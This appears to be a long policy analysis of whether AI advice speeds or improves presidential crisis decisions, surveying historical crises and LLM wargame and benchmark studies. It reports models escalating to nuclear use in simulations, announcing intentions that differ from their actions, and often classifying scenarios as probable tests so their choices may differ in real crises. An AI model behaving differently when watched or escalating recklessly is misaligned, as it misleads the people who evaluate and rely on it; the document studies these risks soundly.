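The Cuban missile crisis is the usual counterexample to the idea that faster decisions are better. John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. That day he and his advisers talked mainly about air strikes, and Kennedy expected to order at least a limited one. By the end of the week he had chosen a naval blockade instead, which he announced on 22 October. Nikita Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove its missiles from Turkey.

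Kennedy had no such bargain ready on the first day. He also did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, wrote in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a different and far riskier course. He was writing about himself and his brother, so his account calls for some caution, but the White House recordings confirm how strongly the group first leaned towards bombing.

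Someone who favours faster AI advice could also point to the same crisis, because fast analysis gave Kennedy time to deliberate. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and analysts recognised the missiles the next day. If they had needed two more weeks, some missiles would have been ready to fire before Kennedy heard of them, and he might not have had a quiet week in which to change his mind. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make the same point about military supply planning, where a staff can use the hours it saves either to respond sooner or to review the plan and explore alternatives. A president in a long crisis will usually gain more from the extra review than from a faster response.

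### When governments recognise an attack too late

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. Israel's defence depended on reservists, and its plans relied on about 48 hours' warning to call them up. Its leaders ordered a large mobilisation only on the morning of the attack. A correct judgment two days earlier would have given Israel the warning it needed, so this is probably one of the strongest cases for anything that helps governments see an attack coming.

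But Israel lost those two days because its analysts relied on a mistaken belief, not because they read too slowly. They had reports of Egyptian and Syrian troops massing, and they knew that Soviet families were leaving both countries. Military intelligence interpreted these reports according to what Israelis later called "the concept", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. A machine working from the same belief would have reached the wrong answer sooner. Israel had also taken costly precautions after an alarm that spring, and when no war came, the next warning was easier to dismiss.

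Prime Minister Golda Meir's choices on the last morning suggest that acting quickly on uncertain advice is safest when the action is reversible. She approved the mobilisation and refused a pre-emptive air strike. If the warning had been wrong, Israel could have sent the reservists home, but it could not have undone an air strike.

Early on 27 February 2014, armed men without insignia seized Crimea's regional parliament. Vladimir Putin denied for weeks that they were Russian soldiers, and Western governments spent days working out what was happening. Russia declared Crimea annexed on 18 March. When Ukraine's acting leaders met on 28 February, a week after their president had fled, they had only a few thousand troops ready to fight. An AI adviser that identified the soldiers within an hour would not have given them any more. A warning ten days earlier might have helped, if somebody in Kyiv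 had been in a position to use it.

### Schelling on haste, and the quick seizure of territory

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of the theory of deterrence, thought the need to hurry was itself a cause of war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a man who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same.

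Schelling applied this to armed forces in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A leader has to act on ambiguous warning if striking first brings a large advantage, or if waiting could mean losing the ability to strike back. Schelling considered this premium on haste the greatest source of danger that peace would turn into all-out war. His remedy was to build forces that could survive an attack, so that a government could wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

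The pressure to act quickly comes mainly from weapons and where they are positioned. An AI adviser does not create that pressure, and may ease it slightly by leaving a president more of the six minutes to decide. The danger is in treating an early answer as a reason to decide early, which may also lead a rival to hurry. CSET warns commanders against hasty decisions based on a false idea of what AI can do, and thinks the risk is greatest in extreme situations.

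The best reply to Schelling is that the faster side does have an advantage when one state tries to seize another's land. Dan Altman, a political scientist, found in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) that states which take territory from one another usually just seize it, and much less often obtain it by threats. Once the attacker holds the ground, the defender has to choose between starting a larger fight and accepting the loss. A defender who deliberates for 13 days may lose the land before reaching a decision.

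This is a serious argument for speed in some conflicts with China. Chinese troops could probably take a small, lightly defended island such as Pratas, which Taiwan controls, in a day or less. An invasion of Taiwan itself would need preparations that satellites should detect weeks ahead. But in both cases, besides recognising the move, the defender needs forces close enough to intervene in time and a leader willing to send them. For Pratas, an American president would gain most from early warning and from ships already nearby.

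### What a faster step does to the whole decision

Even where speed matters, AI makes only some steps of a decision faster. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made an argument in 1967 about processors that applies just as well to committees. If a process takes time *T*, and a tool makes a share *p* of it faster by a factor of *s*, the new total is

*T′ = T(1 − p + p/s)*

The part that the tool does not touch, *T*(1 − *p*), stays as long as before, however good the tool becomes.

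Take an invented 14-hour cycle for advising a president during a blockade, in which each step has to wait for the one before.

| Step | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | 3 | 3 |
| Analysing it | 6 | 1 |
| Drafting options | 3 | 0.5 |
| Meeting to decide | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 6.5 |

AI cuts the two middle steps from 9 hours to 1.5, so *p* is 9/14, *s* is 6, and the formula gives a total of 6.5 hours. Advocates of AI advice can fairly point to that large saving. But collection and the meeting now take 5 of the 6.5 hours, or 77 per cent, up from 36 per cent. A model ten times faster again would finish the middle steps in nine minutes and bring the total down to 5 hours and 9 minutes. No model working only on those steps could bring it below five hours. After the first big gain, then, being a model generation behind China would add minutes to the analysis,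 although the older model's answers might also be worse.

AI can also speed up collection by translating intercepts and searching images. If it halved the three hours, the total would fall to five hours. But some collection consists of waiting for events. A satellite has to pass over the port, an ambassador has to get an appointment, and the Chinese ships have to turn or keep going.

The air tasking cycle shows the same limit in a real process. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect AI to speed up steps that add up to 60 hours of the 72-hour cycle. They think assigning aircraft to missions, for example, could take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. These are projections, since nobody has built the full system. Two of the steps overlap, so together the steps take 48 hours, from 60 hours before the first flights to 12 hours before them. If AI did all of this work instantly and nothing else changed,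 the cycle would still take 24 hours, with 12 for the commander's guidance at the start and 12 between the finished orders and the first flights.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that leaders who see AI move information quickly may underestimate how much time and how many people a hard judgment still needs. In the 14-hour example, an official told to save another hour would find it easier to shorten the meeting than to speed up a satellite. But the meeting gives someone the chance to ask whether Beijing might mean something else, and AI could well give the advisers more to discuss. If it offers them eight options instead of three and they talk for an extra hour, the cycle takes 7.5 hours.

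## Checking whether AI advice improves judgment

AI advice gives a president more insight only if advisers judge a crisis better with it than without it. Public studies almost never test this. Most put language models in charge of imaginary countries, and most of the others test how people respond to machine advice about targets. Both sides of the argument draw stronger conclusions from this research than it supports.

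### What an AI adviser might add

A 2024 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, describes advocates' hope that AI could give planners an "untiring, unwavering advisor" that sets current events in historical context. Planners now guess at the risks of escalation and choose from options that tired officers drew up in a hurry.

A model can read more cables in an hour than a staff can in a week, and a search of public sources might have revealed the school at Minab. It is less certain that reading more improves estimates of intentions. In 1973, for example, Israel's analysts had the important reports but misread them.

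Some evidence suggests that AI produces better options, but it comes from the tactical level. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools drew up courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. The scenario involved several services and went beyond normal Air Force training. Planners can check a tactical plan for errors, for example by confirming that an aircraft has enough fuel to reach its target, but they have no similar way to check a proposal to offer Beijing a quiet deal.

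Models can also discuss strategy competently. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* describes a mock oral examination on 3 February 2026 in which an AI earned an A-minus for answering questions on allied options, military culture and a strategy for keeping hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere. That suggests a model could brief a president about as well as a good senior officer. But examiners grade knowledge and reasoning before anyone can see whether the strategy works.

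An AI adviser could also challenge a group's assumptions. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) mentions REASON, a research programme meant to produce software that tests intelligence analysts' conclusions and helps them improve their arguments. The example rule would allow such software, because the analyst reads its criticism before anything reaches the president's advisers.

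*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a business study, is one of the few to cast a model as an adviser. The model responded to a vice president's proposal about an earlier investment. When the investment had done badly and the vice president wanted to put in more money, the model supported the idea in none of 500 cases, which shows that a model can oppose a superior's plan to continue. When the investment had done well, however, the model usually opposed the vice president whatever the proposal was. It backed more investment in about 6 per cent of cases when the vice president proposed it, and in about 86 per cent when the vice president proposed changing course. If a model disagrees out of habit, its objections give a decision-maker little more information than automatic agreement would.

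### Models in charge of imaginary countries

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) started the debate but is now mainly of historical interest. The study simulated a 14-day crisis among eight nations, all played by the same language model. Each day the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

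All five models escalated early, and none had de-escalated by the end. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human ratings of its answers escalated the most. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models may have learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which analyses escalation more than de-escalation, but they had not tested this. AI companies have long since replaced all five models.

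In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could reduce escalation. They reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to escalate readily. They scored each action from −2 points, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. They changed either the instructions or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

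| Change | Average score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| About 50 words of background on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They ran each version only ten times, on one model, but the experiment does show that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed. It doesn't show whether the advice improved, because the scores don't record whether a nation achieved its objectives. A government that disarmed and gave up its territory would score very well. The result is also awkward for advocates, because if fewer than 50 words can halve a model's aggression, a staff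 officer could presumably write 50 words that increase it, and the president's advisers might never see them.

Simulations with later models have not been calmer. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously.

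At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95 per cent of the games. The 30 possible actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Models launched an all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini did so once on purpose, and GPT-5.2 did so twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

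These figures don't show what a model would recommend to a president. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant, and the players in some scenarios were told that the opportunity might not come again. Every game also produced a winner. The scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in content too, so the deadline may not explain all of the change in GPT-5.2. Even so, anyone testing an AI adviser for missile warnings should set a deadline, because a model that seems cautious with unlimited time may become less so under a six-minute limit.

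Payne's most useful evidence for the example rule is the models' forecasts, because they are judgments of an adversary's intentions. The models usually predicted each other fairly well but failed at some critical moments. In one game, Claude was close to winning with one turn left. It reasoned that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat and might be losing its resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of bluffing might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat just before GPT-5.2 launched a huge attack.

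Israeli intelligence made much the same mistake in 1973. An adviser who read only Gemini's conclusion would have missed the warning in its reasoning, but an analyst who checked the whole text might have found it. But the opponents were other models, so the games are weak evidence of how well a model would assess Xi Jinping.

### Asking the same question again

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, which CSIS published in March 2025, tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than the others. The models also tended to recommend milder action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If that held in practice, Washington would get more aggressive advice than Beijing from the same model about the same crisis.

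CSIS returned to the subject in August 2026 with Scale AI, a company that markets a chatbot for government use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios. Half of the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The team varied the country and the wording, asked each version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

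The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers to the crisis questions, far less often than Payne's games might suggest. They recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Such threats usually failed in Payne's games, where opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. In a sample of answers, the models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

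The inconsistency is more troubling than the average for anyone who wants to rely on this advice. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would not see this variation, and one who wanted a particular answer could exploit it by asking repeatedly. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking five times gives a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Staffs could reduce the problem by running each question many times and reporting how often each answer came up.

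Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on the crisis questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

Multiple-choice questions are a poor imitation of advice. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers to crisis questions and 39 per cent of other answers. In those answers, they mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat held in reserve, as a human adviser might. Recent models also often classify a scenario as a probable test, so their choices in any simulation may differ from those they would make in a real crisis.

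### Comparing models with people

A model's aggression is hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done in the same situation. The most relevant comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave national security experts and language models the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and failed to adjust to differences between opponents. That last failure is a serious fault in a tool for judging intentions. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models and comparable experts.

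Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used newer models but less experienced people. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same briefings and choices that American graduate students had received in four simulations, one of them about Taiwan and the US-China trade war. The models matched the students' choices between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second, after the scenarios had developed.

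By the second round, the models agreed with the students about as often as chance would predict. Each choice had three to six options, so a random pick would match the students' choice between a sixth and a third of the time. That doesn't show the models were wrong, because matching the students isn't a measure of quality, and nobody knows which choices would have turned out best.

Solopova and colleagues also found that the models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about adversaries. Payne's models reasoned about their adversaries constantly, and often ruthlessly. The two studies used different model versions, but the contrast probably owes more to models adapting to the role and rules people give them. If so, testing a general-purpose model reveals little about an adviser that the White House has configured with its own instructions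 and documents, and the government would have to test the configured system.

### How people treat a machine's advice

People can misuse good advice or reject it for bad reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject one even when it deserves trust.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young members of the public with some university education responded to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public followed wrong advice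 from the AI in 9 per cent of trials.

The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They were nearly twice as likely to change them for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one still in testing, a distinction that made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may help. That is plausible, but the cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. A president's advisers who are unsure what Beijing wants may, like the public, have more reason to change theirs.

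Rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

People show signs of aversion in AI targeting too. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) is an experiment with a realistic replica of a military targeting system. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes an abstract, apparently from the same study, that reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Participants assessed the recommendations more thoughtfully when the system explained them. The aversion counts against the common assumption that people simply approve whatever the computer suggests,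 but it doesn't prove that they reject the right suggestions.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) comes closest to the strategic level. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws many of its future generals and admirals. Each officer rated a series of imaginary AI systems that varied in nine ways, including precision, autonomy and regulation. On a scale from zero to one, average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it.

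That last result counts against seeing limits only as a drawback. If officers trust regulated AI more, a limit might lead them to use AI advice they would otherwise ignore. But Lushenko measured what officers said about trust, not how well they decided. Although he presents the study as about strategic decisions, his scenario describes an army adopting a new technology in a large war and gives casualty figures. Nobody in the survey received a briefing from a model or had to act on one.

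Lushenko also cites research suggesting that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The best-known source for this finding is a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. In the same review, people did better on average with AI than without it. This second comparison is the one that matters here, because the president will make the decision either way. However, the experiments used tasks that researchers could score, and a decision about a blockade can't be scored when it is made.

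### Why advising is different from acting

Nobody has yet compared leaders who have AI advice with leaders who don't.

| Study | Who made the choices | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, Elbaum and Panter, Payne | Models | Other models or settings |
| The two CSIS benchmarks | Models | Other models |
| Lamparth and colleagues, Solopova and colleagues | Models and people, separately | Models against people |
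| Kahn and colleagues | People with advice, on aircraft | The same people before the advice |
| Lushenko | Officers, who rated their trust | Different imaginary systems |

A model's choice takes effect at once in a simulation, but in the White House somebody would have to read the recommendation, agree with it and persuade the president. The first reader might reject a reckless recommendation, in which case the simulations exaggerate the danger. But a mild-looking sentence about Beijing's intentions could shape a discussion without anyone treating it as a recommendation, and no test in which models choose actions would detect that.

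A little algebra makes the missing quantities clear. Let *h* be the chance that the advisers judge the adversary's intentions correctly without AI. Let *c* be the chance that AI advice corrects them when they would have been wrong, and *w* the chance that it misleads them when they would have been right. The advice then changes their accuracy by

*(1 − h)c − hw*

Suppose that AI advice corrects 30 per cent of a team's wrong judgments (*c*) and spoils 10 per cent of its right ones (*w*). A team that would be right 70 per cent of the time without the advice is right 72 per cent of the time with it. A team that would be right 80 per cent of the time drops to 78 per cent, because it has fewer wrong judgments to correct and more right ones to spoil. These figures are invented, but they show how the same AI adviser could help an inexperienced staff and harm an expert one.

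Automation bias raises *w*, and algorithm aversion lowers *c*. The example rule is meant to reduce *w* by having an analyst remove unsupported judgments. It will also lower *c* if the analyst is late or deletes a correct judgment. A better model should improve both numbers, though perhaps by less than its accuracy improves. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate, presumably because they stopped looking for mistakes.

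The insight argument therefore has some support, but less where its advocates most need it. AI can find facts and draft plans, and people often do better with its help on tasks that researchers can score. At least some of this benefit probably carries over to a president's advisers. For judgments about what an adversary intends, which are the only ones the example rule delays, the evidence is much weaker and some of it is worrying.

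### An experiment that would settle most of it

Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, and a government could run a good one. It would recruit former National Security Council staff, intelligence analysts and war-college officers, put them in teams of four, and randomly assign the teams to three groups. The first group would work without AI, the second would have an AI adviser, and the third would have the same adviser under the example rule. Every team would include an analyst, so that the third group wouldn't benefit from having an extra person.

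The games would need new crises, because a model's training data already includes how the Cuban missile crisis ended. Experts on China would play the Chinese government, and before each game they would write down their intentions and seal them. The American teams would all receive the same reports, some of them misleading, and would estimate the probability of each possible intention before choosing a response. Researchers could then score the estimates against the sealed answer. In some games, they would plant a false judgment in the AI's memo to measure how often it misled a team that would otherwise have been right. Teams would have six minutes in some games and several days in others.

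If AI raised the share of correct judgments from 60 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 350 judgments in each group to detect the difference reliably. If each team worked through ten crises, the study would need at least 35 teams per group, or 420 people in all. It would be expensive, but the Pentagon could afford it. If the group under the example rule did no better than the group without AI, the decision-advantage objection to the rule would be strong. If it did about as well as the group with unrestricted advice, the objection would be hard to defend.

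Smaller effects would be impractical to detect. If the rule removed only a tenth of a 10-point gain, detecting the loss would take more than 30,000 judgments in each group. The experiment also could not show whether the rule prevents a war in one crisis out of 200, because no simulation can reproduce the consequences a real war would have for the people deciding.

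## Estimating what advantage is left when the rival also adopts AI

AI advice gives an American president an advantage over China's leaders only if it helps the president more than China's own AI helps them. Anyone who opposes limiting such advice because of competition with China therefore has to estimate how much each side gains.

### Equal gains in speed cancel out

In the invented blockade, AI cut the American advisory cycle from 14 hours to 6.5. If Chinese staffs save the same 7.5 hours, neither government has an advantage in speed, but the crisis moves faster. If each government waits for the other's move before preparing its own, a move and a reply take 13 hours instead of 28, so a week has room for almost 13 exchanges instead of six. Ambassadors, allies and mediators then have less than half as long to intervene between moves.

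Suppose the example rule adds an hour to the American cycle because everyone waits for the analyst. Washington then takes 7.5 hours and Beijing 6.5, so Washington is an hour behind. A complete ban on AI would put it 7.5 hours behind. An official who warns that the analyst's check would lose the whole benefit of AI is describing the effect of a ban.

When both sides use AI, their gains in insight don't always cancel out. If AI helps Beijing see that an American convoy carries only food, Washington benefits too, because China is less likely to fire on it. But when AI helps one side locate the other's submarines, the other side is worse off. The example rule delays judgments about intentions, which each government often wants the other to get right.

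### The fear of a race in speed

Chinese and American writers have both imagined where competition in speed might lead. In 2017 the analyst Elsa Kania introduced American readers to the Chinese idea of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow and commanders have to leave most decisions to machines. That year John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, used the word "hyperwar" for a conflict in which humans make almost none of the decisions in Boyd's loop.

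Two rivals can both give up human checks even if neither wants that outcome. For example, two navies might each require an officer to approve every interception. If one drops the requirement to save ten seconds, the other might follow because it is afraid of being slower. They would then be equally fast again, but neither would have an officer checking, and neither could safely restore the check alone.

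The pressure to decide quickly is weaker in a blockade, where a government seldom loses anything by replying an hour later. Leaders might still hurry if they believed their rival was gaining from speed. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a congressional commission that military AI could leave policymakers less time for high-stakes decisions. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports that many Chinese defence experts share this worry and fear rapid, uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war.

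Despite their shared fear, each side cites the other as a reason to hurry. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examine procurement requests from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and find that it wants AI to speed up its decisions and counter American strengths. They argue that China's short purchasing schedules should motivate Washington to reform its own. Their advice may well be sensible, and they also want adoption to be responsible, but a Chinese analyst could use the Pentagon's January memorandum to make the same argument in Beijing.

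### How long a lead in models lasts

The public gap between American and Chinese models is a matter of months. A limit might sacrifice a large advantage if the gap were years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones that companies keep on their own servers. For each open model, it counts the days since a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December, the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag will keep growing by a day each day until a better open model appears.

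Other measures give different results. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese model trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on another index in October. An older forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may be tuning open models to well-known tests, which would make the public benchmarks understate China's lag.

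Three or four months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between models on sale. The gap between the two governments could be larger, because American companies hold unreleased models and might share them with Washington first, as *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes. It could be smaller if Chinese companies also have unreleased models. None of these indexes measures how well a model judges a foreign leader's intentions.

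Copying helps keep the gap short. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", so it needs access to the teacher's outputs but not its code or weights. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which a student model that cost $600 to train followed instructions about as well as one that cost $82,000. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models through millions of exchanges (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). They say distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, and that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K3, on data from Claude Fable 5.

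Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own architecture. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026) adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies strengthened their defences against copying. This suggests that Chinese developers can do more than copy, but it doesn't show how much copying contributed, because they could have used answers collected earlier from American models.

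The cause of the short gap hardly matters for a limit on AI advice, because Chinese companies copy commercial products and a rule about what reaches the president's advisers would not affect that copying. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. Both governments may therefore have AI advisers that share some of the same strengths and mistakes.

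### Why integration may matter more

Elbaum argues that the Pentagon will have a strategic advantage as long as American companies lead in frontier models. He grants that a model is necessary but not sufficient, because the armed forces must also test it, deploy it and fit it into their work. Probasco and colleagues go further and warn that a lead in models doesn't guarantee that the American military will beat the PLA at putting AI to use.

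They are probably right. Anyone with enough servers can copy a model's weights in hours, but a government needs much longer to connect the model to classified reports, correct old databases and teach staff when to distrust an answer. The school at Minab shows why this work matters, since a better model could not have helped officers who never asked it to check their data.

A simple sum shows how the two leads combine. Let *M* be the number of months by which American models are ahead, *C* the months China's military takes to put a new model to work, and *U* the months the American government takes. The lead in actual use is

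*M + C − U*

This estimate uses three months for *M* and a guess of six for *C*. If Washington meets Hegseth's 30-day target, *U* is one month and the American lead is eight. A rule requiring 60 more days of testing cuts the lead to six months. But if bad data and untrained staff push *U* up to 12, the lead is minus three, meaning China would be using a comparable model three months before the United States. The example rule doesn't change the lead, because it lets staffs use the model from the first day.

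Integration can also be an argument against limits, because people learn to use a tool by using it, and a ban would deprive American staffs of that practice. But a safeguard that has analysts check a model's judgments every week may improve the practice, because they will learn where the model tends to fail, and that knowledge is harder for a rival to copy than the model.

### What China's military wants from AI

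Chinese doctrine describes military modernisation in three stages, which Stokes explains as mechanisation (modern equipment), informatisation (linking that equipment through networks) and "intelligentisation" (adding AI and other new technologies). Since 2020 Beijing has pursued all three at once. The aim is to find and strike weak points in the systems that connect an enemy's forces, such as communications and supply, which requires processing more data than people can handle in time. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the PLA to "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*).

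The procurement requests show that China's military wants AI for strategic advice as well as for weapons. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some were for software that would combine news, social media and business data to forecast unrest and political tension abroad. One was for a system that could predict "the future direction of such events", and another was for AI to help commanders plan responses to major international events. Many contracts were small and allowed only three to six months for delivery, which suggests they were experiments.

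More recent records also support this. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a report in which two House of Representatives committees found that the PLA had sought servers able to run the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system.

A request for software is evidence only of what the buyer wants. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the systems worked or whether the PLA adopted them, and their collection contains no classified documents. In February 2024, Stokes expected Beijing to hesitate to use AI for political and strategic decisions because the technology was immature and party leaders insist on tight control. The technology has improved greatly since then, but the leaders' insistence on control remains. There is no public evidence that Xi receives advice from a language model.

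### Doubts about commanders and machines

China's leaders may want AI advice partly because they distrust their own officers. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, adds that leaders might use AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal generals. If so, China could gain more from AI advice than the United States does, because its officers make more mistakes that the software could correct.

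But the same distrust may spoil the software's data. Lim (2026) writes in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that five of the six men Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are no longer on it. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and an AI system that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggeration and make it look more authoritative. Lim is inferring this, since nobody outside China can inspect the data, but new disciplinary rules do warn officers against "fabricated training results".

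Lim's argument applies to some kinds of advice more than others. A general's fear doesn't make satellite images less accurate. Inflated readiness reports would have less effect on an estimate of American intentions, which would draw mainly on foreign news and intelligence. But they would badly distort an estimate of whether China's own forces could win. If that made Xi overconfident, it would be bad for the United States, even though the error would count as a Chinese disadvantage.

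Chinese experts also have technical doubts. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the writers thought the PLA was behind the American military in developing and fielding AI. They worried about poor military data, sensors, standards and testing, and about untrustworthy systems that might start wars or hit friendly forces. Language models have changed almost completely since then, so these articles are better evidence of the experts' attitudes than of China's present abilities. The attitudes seem to have lasted. In June 2026 the military's official newspaper, the PLA Daily, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" and warned of models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*.

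China's command structure also adds delay. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Larry Wortzel, who studies the PLA, as saying that political commissars have the same authority as commanders and may hinder quick decisions made with AI. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, likewise thinks centralised decision-making could limit what the PLA gets from decision support. If an analyst's check takes the US an hour, that hour has to be compared with the delays in the Chinese system, which the party accepts for the sake of control.

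### Whether China disregards human oversight

In its June memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of deploying AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The PLA's procurement requests support the charge about civil liberties, at least as far as China's intentions go. They include face and gait recognition, tools for recovering deleted data from phones, and software for making deepfakes.

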